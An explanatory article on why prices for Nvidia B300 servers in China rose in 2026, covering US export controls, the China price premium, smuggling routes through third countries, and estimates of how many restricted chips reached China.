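# Why Nvidia server prices in China doubled after the 2026 crackdown on chip smuggling

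## What is a B300 server, and why can Nvidia not sell it to China?

In April 2026, the price of an Nvidia B300 server in China reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million), up from about 4 million yuan in late 2025. The figures come from anonymous industry sources who spoke to Reuters, whose report ran in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. US rules bar Nvidia from selling the server to Chinese customers, so buyers there had relied on a black market. The sources attributed the increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand.

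### The machine

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. It first sold them for drawing 3D scenes in video games, which mostly involves doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Running an AI model takes the same kind of arithmetic. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a computer runs the model by multiplying the input by those parameters, layer after layer.

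During training, the GPUs run text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the words that come next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, which takes thousands of GPUs weeks or months for the largest models. Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to answer requests. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read parameters from memory again for every token. Inference therefore depends heavily on how much memory is beside the chip and how fast the chip can read it.

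A B300 server holds eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, connected by links fast enough for all eight to work on one AI model. Nvidia sells its own version, the DGX B300, and manufacturers such as Supermicro build theirs around the same eight-GPU set. Nvidia announced the chip at its 2025 GTC conference, promising 50% more memory and computing power than the earlier B200, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025). Servers began shipping that September. The DGX B300 takes up about 44 centimetres of rack height and, according to Nvidia, draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of a dozen American homes, so a buyer needs a proper data centre to run one.

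Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor so that data travels only a short distance. Eight GPUs have 2.3 terabytes in total, but Nvidia lists 2.1 for the DGX B300. The difference is probably memory that software can't use, since a footnote in Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) labels the 288 gigabytes as physical memory.

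The chip's speed is usually given as 14 petaFLOPS, or 14,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second, at FP4 precision. FP4 stores each number in four bits, which allows only sixteen values. Many trained models still work well with numbers this coarse, and each parameter then takes up half a byte. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes for its parameters at this precision. Two B300s can hold that, which leaves the server's other six for further copies of the model or for the working memory used by each user's conversation.

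The figure of 14 petaFLOPS per GPU is rounded up from 13.5, based on the 108 petaFLOPS Nvidia gives for the whole DGX B300. Nvidia also advertises 144 for the server, but that applies only to "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip some of the numbers because they are zero. Nvidia also cites benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which systems of this generation produced tokens for as little as 1/35 of the cost on Hopper, the H200's generation. That is a vendor's best case, but even a fraction of that gap would matter to a company that sells tokens.

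### How the controls work

The United States restricts exports of the B300 based on its performance, rather than banning it by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires a licence to export chips above certain performance levels to certain countries or companies. BIS reviews some applications case by case, weighing each on its merits. It reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them by default. Some lawyers regard this as effectively a bar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The B300 falls under the presumption of denial, which is what people mean when they call it banned.

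BIS introduced these controls on 7 October 2022. They covered the A100, which Nvidia had launched in 2020, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the link between GPUs slowed to below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how this pattern continued after that, with BIS controlling a chip and Nvidia designing a weaker one that falls just outside the rule.

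BIS closed the A800 gap in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the performance test, which now measured a chip's total processing power and how densely the chip packs it, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip. The rule also covered more countries, because chips could reach China through them. From November 2023, exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence, wherever the company itself was. BIS repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. A B300 therefore needs a licence whether it goes to a Chinese firm's head office in Shenzhen or to its subsidiary in Singapore.

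The US then loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration also required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, then in August 2025 approved its sale on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers would be allowed to buy the much more powerful H200. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented in foreign data centres.

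The H200 decision produced the current test for which chips China may get. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, offers case-by-case review to chips that stay below two limits. One is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on one scale. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, the figure in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The B300 performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 56,000, well above the limit.

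The other limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia (2025) lists a total of 64 terabytes a second for the eight GPUs in a DGX B300. That is 8,000 gigabytes a second for each GPU, so the B300 exceeds this limit too.

Even a chip that passes must meet further conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that China will get no more than half as many units of the product as US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, testing brings them to the United States first, and the government collects a 25% import tariff on them there.

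The table compares the five Nvidia products mentioned most often in reports on this market. The memory sizes of the B200 and B300 come from a comparison by the reseller Exxact (2025). The TPP figures marked "about" were calculated using the method above and rounded.

| GPU | Announced | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP | Direct export from the US to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
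| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | about 5,000 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| H200 | 2023 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | about 36,000 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 56,000 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| RTX 6000 Pro | 2025 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | about 8,000 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

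Unlike the other chips, the RTX 6000 Pro is a card for workstations and ordinary servers, with cheaper graphics memory. For it and the A100, "case-by-case" follows from the two limits, and a seller would still have to meet the other conditions. A licence also does not guarantee delivery. Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had sent only small shipments of AI chips to China by September 2026, after the two governments had disagreed for months over the terms for the H200.

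### Washington's reasons and Beijing's objection

The US government justifies the controls on military grounds. In its 2023 rule, BIS argued that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS hoped to hinder the chips' use in weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. By November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it had added cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. US officials also point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to put commercial technology to military use. A rule that blocked only military buyers would not cover chips sold to an internet company, even though those chips may end up serving the army.

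Officials also openly acknowledge an economic aim. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls as an effort to sustain the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities. People who share that aim disagree about how to achieve it. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) presents the government's argument alongside a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop rival chips. Opponents of looser rules reply that China pursues self-reliance in chips whatever Washington does, and that sales would only supply China until it can make its own. The Trump administration has compromised by allowing sales of the H200 but not the B300.

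China's government rejects the security argument. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and its Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and disrupting normal trade in chips. Beijing has also retaliated with export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, and with an antitrust case against Nvidia. When Chinese regulators cleared an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, they attached terms on continued supply to Chinese customers, but US law now forbids Nvidia to supply those customers with its best products. In September 2025 the regulators announced that Nvidia had broken the terms.

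Although Beijing wants Nvidia's chips, in 2025 it raised security concerns about the H20 and in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China as a weaker version of the RTX 6000 Pro. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may use such complaints as leverage to obtain better hardware.

### Illegal in one country, traded in another

US export controls still apply to these chips after Nvidia sells them. The export control statute covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether or not the person responsible is American. Chips made in Taiwan are also covered, because BIS extends its rules to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Shipping chips to Hong Kong does not avoid the controls either, because US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China,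 as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A trader in Shenzhen who sells a B300 server to a data centre in Beijing therefore needs a US licence, and would almost certainly not get one. The same is true for resales of less powerful chips such as the H200, because the January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review only for exports directly from the United States. It kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for resale inside China. Whether the sale of an H200 is legal under US law can therefore depend on how the chip reached the buyer.

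Chinese police and courts do not enforce American export rules. The hardware journalists of Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities for *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) and found middlemen, users and repair shops willing to talk on camera about controlled GPUs. They concluded that in China "it's just a market". Several people used the same idiom to tell them that the authorities "open one eye, close one eye". The film came out in August 2025, a month before the first B300 servers shipped, so it is direct evidence only about the trade in earlier GPUs and the general attitude, and indirect evidence about million-dollar servers.

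China's Customs Law defines smuggling as evading customs supervision to avoid tax or get around a Chinese ban or restriction on imports. An importer who declares a server truthfully and pays the taxes due has not smuggled it in that sense, even if the export broke US law, unless Beijing has restricted the product itself. Import value-added tax is 13%, or 520,000 yuan on a machine worth 4 million, so hiding even one such server from customs evades enough tax to pass the threshold for criminal liability, which is 100,000 yuan for an individual and 200,000 for a company. A later buyer inside China faces less legal risk than the importer, but knowingly buying smuggled goods directly from the smuggler is also an offence.

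American law still affects Chinese buyers indirectly, because BIS can put a company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from a range of US goods. The Reuters sources said many Chinese technology companies keep Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of sanctions. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so the owner of a B300 server in China has to find someone else to repair it.

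## What was reported in April 2026, and what do the figures show?

*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), published by Reuters on 30 April 2026, reported that the server's price in China had risen from about 4 million yuan to about 7 million yuan ($1 million). The report relied on four people in the industry. Only two of them gave US figures, which put the price there at about $550,000, up from around $500,000 late in 2025.

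The sources said that prices in China had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the black market came under pressure. They linked the shortage to the US prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March. The report also cited Chinese companies' growing need for chips to produce tokens and uncertainty over H200 exports. Pan and colleagues gave no prices for the months in between, so their figures don't show how much of the increase came before the prosecution. In the statement they quoted, Nvidia called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure" and told its partners to comply strictly with the rules, but it neither confirmed nor disputed the price.

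### Did the price double?

Reuters wrote that the price had "nearly doubled". It rose 75%, from 4 million yuan to 7 million. Semafor, summarising the news the same day, wrote that prices for "some Nvidia servers" had "doubled to nearly $1 million". This slightly overstates the rise and slightly understates the price, which was $1.025 million at the exchange rate Reuters printed, 6.83 yuan to the dollar. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) uses "nearly double" to compare the Chinese price with the US price. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both ratios were close to 1.8 in April.

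Reuters also did not specify whether 7 million yuan was the asking price or the price buyers paid. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"), an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reported that sellers in Shenzhen had quoted between 5.5 million and 7 million yuan in April for a server in stock, according to people in the trade. The Reuters figure is at the top of that range. One middleman said he had brought one B300 server from Japan in March and another in April, and later calculated that the two had been worth more than 10 million yuan at Shenzhen prices. At the midpoint of the quoted range, 6.25 million yuan, the rise since late 2025 would be 56%. But prices were moving quickly, and the lower quotes may come from earlier in the month.

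The starting figure of 4 million yuan has better support. Chinese chip traders interviewed by the Financial Times in June said Nvidia's DGX B300 had cost that much six months earlier, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. But these traders were anonymous too, and some may also have spoken to Reuters.

### The rent

Some companies that could no longer afford to buy a server looked into renting one. Pan and colleagues reported rents as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, presumably for a whole server. That is about 33 yuan, or $4.65, per GPU per hour if the machine is available 24 hours a day.

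At that rent, an owner who had paid 4 million yuan would recover the price in 21 months, and one who had paid 7 million would need 37. Electricity makes little difference, because running a 14-kilowatt machine all month at 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour costs about 7,000 yuan. A breakdown would matter much more, because Nvidia will not repair the server. Since 190,000 yuan was the highest rent mentioned, many owners would have had to wait longer than 37 months. Still, a payback of about three years suggests a buyer could have had an ordinary business reason to pay 7 million yuan.

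It is harder to tell whether renting cost more in China than in the United States. In October 2026 American cloud companies charged between $7.10 and $17.80 an hour for a B300 GPU, according to Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents out other Nvidia chips. Those are on-demand rates, which are normally higher than the rates for customers who commit to a year. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* describes a Financial Times survey in June that found GPU rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. Chinese rents had previously been lower because smuggled chips were plentiful.

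### Working out the China premium

Part of the increase in China also happened in the United States, where B300 servers became about 10% more expensive over the same months. The China premium separates the two. It is the price of a server in China divided by its US price at the same date, minus one. A premium of zero means that the server costs the same in both countries, and a premium of 100% means that it costs twice as much in China. (By this definition, the "5x to 6x markup" in the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, is a premium of 400% to 500%.)

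At 7 yuan to the dollar, the calculation for late 2025 is:

- 4 million yuan ÷ 7 = about $570,000
- $570,000 ÷ $500,000 = 1.14, a premium of 14%

And for April 2026:

- 7 million yuan ÷ 7 = $1 million
- $1 million ÷ $550,000 = 1.82, a premium of 82%

The ratio of the Chinese price to the US price rose from 1.14 to 1.82, or by about 59%. Together with the 10% rise in the US price, this accounts for the whole 75% increase in China (1.59 × 1.10 = 1.75). If the ratio had stayed at 1.14, the server would have cost 4.4 million yuan in April. So 0.4 million of the 3 million yuan increase matches the rise in the US price, and the other 2.6 million is specific to China.

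The 14% premium for late 2025 is much less certain than the 82% premium for April. All four prices are round numbers, and if each could be wrong by 5%, the late 2025 premium could be between 3% and 26%, and the April premium between 65% and 101%. The premiums also depend on the exchange rate. OODA Loop's summary of the Financial Times report converts the earlier price of 4 million yuan to about $550,000, while Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, converts it to $589,000. With a US price of $500,000, the premium is 10% using the first figure and 18% using the second. For April, the exchange rate Reuters printed gives a premium of 86% instead of 82%.

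Chinese tax could account for almost the entire premium in late 2025. Reuters did not specify whether its prices included the 13% import value-added tax. If they did, the prices before tax were 3.54 million and 6.19 million yuan, which lowers the late 2025 premium to 1% and the later one to 61%. Market practice varies. Caijing saw a September contract with a tax-inclusive price, but also described a sale of AMD servers in which the buyer and seller argued over the tax because the seller would bear only 10%. A Chinese company with a valid invoice can normally deduct this tax from what it owes on its own sales, so the price before tax is a fairer comparison with an American quote.

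### What does a B300 server cost in the United States?

The premium also depends on the US price, on which the two main news reports disagree. The Financial Times wrote in June that a DGX B300 "typically retails in the US at about $400,000", according to OODA Loop. At that price, the premium was 43% in late 2025 and 150% in April.

Nvidia publishes no list prices for the B300, according to Thunder Compute, which puts reseller quotes for an eight-GPU system at $550,000 to $650,000 in 2026. The Next Web called $550,000 the "US list price", but Reuters did not.

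Several resellers post undated prices online. The cheapest server in Esaitech's *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers* starts at $460,000, with only 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is very little for a machine of this size. *Supermicro GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NB3RT*, from the Ohio company AVADirect, lists a server with 2 terabytes of memory and 48-core processors at $504,189. AVADirect's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NB3RT-01-G2* lists a version with 64-core processors at $522,559, but that machine is on back order, so buyers may not be able to get that price today.

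The table shows the premium for each US price, at 7 yuan to the dollar. Every row except the Reuters row uses the same US price for both dates.

| US price | Source of the US price | Premium, late 2025 (4 million yuan) | Premium, April 2026 (7 million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Financial Times, via OODA Loop | 43% | 150% |
| $460,000 | Esaitech | 24% | 117% |
| $504,189 | AVADirect, 48-core version | 13% | 98% |
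| $522,559 | AVADirect, 64-core version | 9% | 91% |
| $500,000, then $550,000 | Reuters, via Pan and colleagues | 14% | 82% |

The premium varies a lot between the rows, but the growth in the ratio of Chinese to US prices varies much less. The ratio rises by 75% if the US price stayed the same and by 59% if it rose by 10%, whether the US price started at $400,000 or $500,000. Mixing the two news reports would exaggerate the growth. With a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $400,000 for April, the premium would jump from 14% to 150%, and much of that jump would come from switching sources.

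### Can the gap between $400,000 and $550,000 be explained?

The equipment around the GPUs explains some of the price difference. Supermicro's B300 server has room for eight storage drives and up to 8 terabytes of memory, four times as much memory as in the AVADirect machines. Memory became expensive in 2026. In August, Outlook Business relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia customers faced price increases of more than 15% on some servers shipping from early 2027, depending partly on how much memory they contained. A well-equipped server could therefore easily cost $550,000 when a bare one costs $460,000.

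Differences in equipment may also distort the comparison with China. The contract Caijing saw was for a "B300 (3T)", which probably means 3 terabytes of memory. If such machines are typical in Shenzhen, part of the premium over AVADirect's prices is for the extra memory.

The gap is harder to explain because the Financial Times figure is for Nvidia's own DGX B300, which comes with about 31 terabytes of internal storage, Nvidia's operating system and three years of support. One would expect it to cost more than a basic server from another company, and in Britain it does. Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* lists it at £539,999.99. The page does not state whether this includes the 20% British VAT, but it probably does, since removing the tax leaves £449,999.99, another typical shop price. At $1.30 to the pound, the price before tax is about $585,000.

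American sales tax is too small to account for the difference. It rarely exceeds 10%, while $550,000 is 37.5% more than $400,000.

A more likely explanation is that sources for Reuters and the Financial Times had different buyers in mind. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), an earlier Financial Times investigation, found eight-GPU B200 systems selling in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the "average selling price" in the United States. That implies a US price of roughly $290,000 to $330,000. Such an average includes the biggest customers, who order thousands of GPUs and negotiate discounts, whereas a reseller's quote is for someone buying one or two machines. The $400,000 figure for the B300 may be a similar average, even though the newspaper called it a retail price. Prices were also rising, and the figure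 may have been a few months out of date.

The Reuters figure of $550,000 is the better comparison for a Chinese company that wants a handful of servers, because a similar American company would pay about that much. It is less useful for estimating a smuggler's profit. A premium of 14% in late 2025 would have left about $70,000 per server to cover front companies, transport through a third country and the risk of prison, which seems very little. In a study published the day before the Reuters report, the research group Epoch AI noted that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Two deals listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) had ratios of about 1.3 and 2.1. With a US price of $400,000, the ratio for a B300 server in late 2025 is 1.43, which fits that range much better than the 1.14 implied by a 14% premium, so the smugglers were probably buying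 their servers for well under $500,000.

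## How did banned servers reach China before the crackdown?

Most smuggled servers probably began as ordinary sales to companies outside China. Nvidia often has no direct dealings with the companies that use its chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), explained that a chip may change hands several times, passing through server makers, distributors and resellers before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, in which a buyer orders goods for a permitted destination and sends them on to a forbidden one.

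### The supply chain

A manufacturer such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds Nvidia's GPUs into a server and sells it, directly or through a distributor, to a company in a country where the sale is legal. In the best-known cases that country was in Southeast Asia. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged two versions of this step most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. In the other, front companies that operate as real cloud providers order large volumes directly from manufacturers and send some of the servers on.

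Intermediaries then arranged transport to Hong Kong or the mainland, where Chinese distributors took over. The distributors Wu and Olcott traced in 2025 came from the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui. Their customers used the servers themselves or rented them out.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Erich Grunewald (2026), who worked on the CNAS estimates, sees a common pattern in the known cases. A little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need, and gets them anyway. In the case that led US prosecutors to charge a Supermicro co-founder, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

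Inside China, the servers could also pass through unlikely companies. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### What each party earned and risked

The manufacturer received its usual price. Employees who knew where the servers were going risked prosecution. US law allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, as well as civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal.

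The companies and brokers further along the chain shared the difference between the manufacturer's price and the price in China. Three deals for H100s, the GPU that preceded the H200, give an idea of its size. One seller delivered about 2,000 for $103 million, another handled an order of 2,400 for $120 million, and a third sold 4,800 for $230 million. If the GPUs all came in eight-GPU servers, the Chinese price was about $410,000, $400,000 and $380,000 per server, respectively.

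What the smugglers paid is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that the manufacturer charged about $50 million for the servers in the $103 million deal and $180 million for those in the $230 million deal, or $200,000 and $300,000 per server. This difference in estimated cost is the main reason the two deals have very different markups. The estimates leave between $80,000 and $210,000 per server for all the middlemen, before transport and other expenses.

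CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported by The New York Times and The Information. By comparison, BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. CNAS also noted that earlier smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, so the risk may have looked small to smugglers.

The legal risk was greater for companies and brokers in third countries, whose own governments could prosecute them. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Chinese distributors had less to fear from the law, but they could lose money if a shipment did not arrive. End users got computing power they could not buy legally, but they gave up Nvidia's repair service, risked US sanctions, and could lose their deposits to dishonest brokers.

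### What investigators found

C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for an August 2024 New York Times investigation by Ana Swanson and Claire Fu. The group found 12 state-affiliated entities that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began in October 2022. Some of the buyers were already on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation.

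The reporters also spoke to 11 of the nearly 100 businesses that claimed to offer the chips. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another told them about the $103 million deal and showed them photographs and a message from his supplier about the delivery. This is good evidence that large deals took place, but traders have some reason to exaggerate, and the procurement documents cover only buyers that have to publish their contracts.

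Other reporters got similar answers. The Wall Street Journal had counted more than 70 distributors a month earlier and contacted 25 of them. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited interviews by The Information with people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per GPU, the approximate price in the three deals above, the eight networks' deals would total at least 16,000 H100s if no two networks counted the same deal.

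A year later, Wu and Olcott estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in a three-month period that began after the US government restricted the H20. Their estimate drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. The B200 was the most sought-after product. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion would buy about 24,000 chips. One seller accounted for nearly $400 million of the sales, so the total depends heavily on that company's records.

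Public contracts show much smaller amounts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), often within large orders for other equipment and from regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia products. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s. Another example, from Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender, which shows demand but not delivery.

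Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. But the method finds only chips named in public documents, and internet companies don't publish their purchases. In September, C4ADS (2026) reported 50 more shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate.

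Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Diverted servers could explain the $3.2 billion gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate trade, because customs offices usually record imports by country of origin. A server made in Malaysia and resold by a Hong Kong dealer can count as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's figures and an import from Malaysia in China's. If smuggled servers make up most of the gap, their importers declared them to Chinese customs, which is consistent with China not enforcing the American rules.

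There is less published evidence about the B300 itself. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is enough for four servers. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, and China Telecom also operates outside mainland China. The discovery also doesn't show whether the chips arrived before or after the crackdown.

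### How many chips in total?

Researchers have revised their estimates of chip smuggling upwards. CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* still put the number in the tens of thousands, compared with roughly a million Nvidia GPUs delivered legally in 2024, most of them weakened versions. In June 2025 CNAS published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

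Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI published its own model in April 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, including its attempt to add the CNAS and Zakaria figures. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as a little over two. The brackets show the researchers' 90% confidence ranges.

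| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | CNAS and Zakaria | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
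| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%. Since nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, Epoch AI based this assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). This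 method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

It then made a second estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller per year. It added about a fifth for chips that end users got without going through these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. It then combined the two methods, giving more weight to the first, for an estimate of 660,000.

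Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the GPUs. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, though Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

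Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The effect on Epoch AI's final estimate would be smaller, because its model already included the possibility that none of the missing chips had gone to China. Other reporting suggests the estimate could be too low. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025, although nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

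### Is it "a drop in the bucket"?

In 2025 Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense. But by October 2026, when Lava's discovery became public, it was calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

This is a reasonable description of Nvidia's own business. The company's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 was about $47 billion. Wu and Olcott found $1 billion of sales over roughly the same months, which is about 2% of that revenue, even including the smugglers' markup. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025.

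The same chips matter much more for China, which has little computing power from other sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding 3% for smuggled chips brings China to about 8%, so they make up more than a third of its total. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would be about a fifth of China's computing power, and at the high end, well over half.

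Other estimates of China's total computing power give a lower smuggled share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from how much computing Chinese AI companies need. Zakaria had got 2.7 million by counting chips, including those that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 24% of either total. In October 2026 Epoch AI also released estimates based on customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* found that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. That makes the smuggled share roughly 30% if the 10% already includes smuggled chips, and 23% if it does not.

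CNAS's estimate for 2024 was lower. It estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training that year and 6% of what it acquired for inference, with upper limits of 40% and 30%. More recently, Grunewald said that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Even the median CNAS figures are large enough to matter, because the controls are meant to limit China's computing power. Epoch AI compares its own median with the total computing power of xAI, a leading American AI company, at the end of 2025.

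### When banned chips were cheap

Banned chips were sometimes cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. In September 2024, Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott reported in the Financial Times that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, or 75 cents per GPU. Similar American companies charged about $10 an hour, so the Chinese price was about 40% lower.

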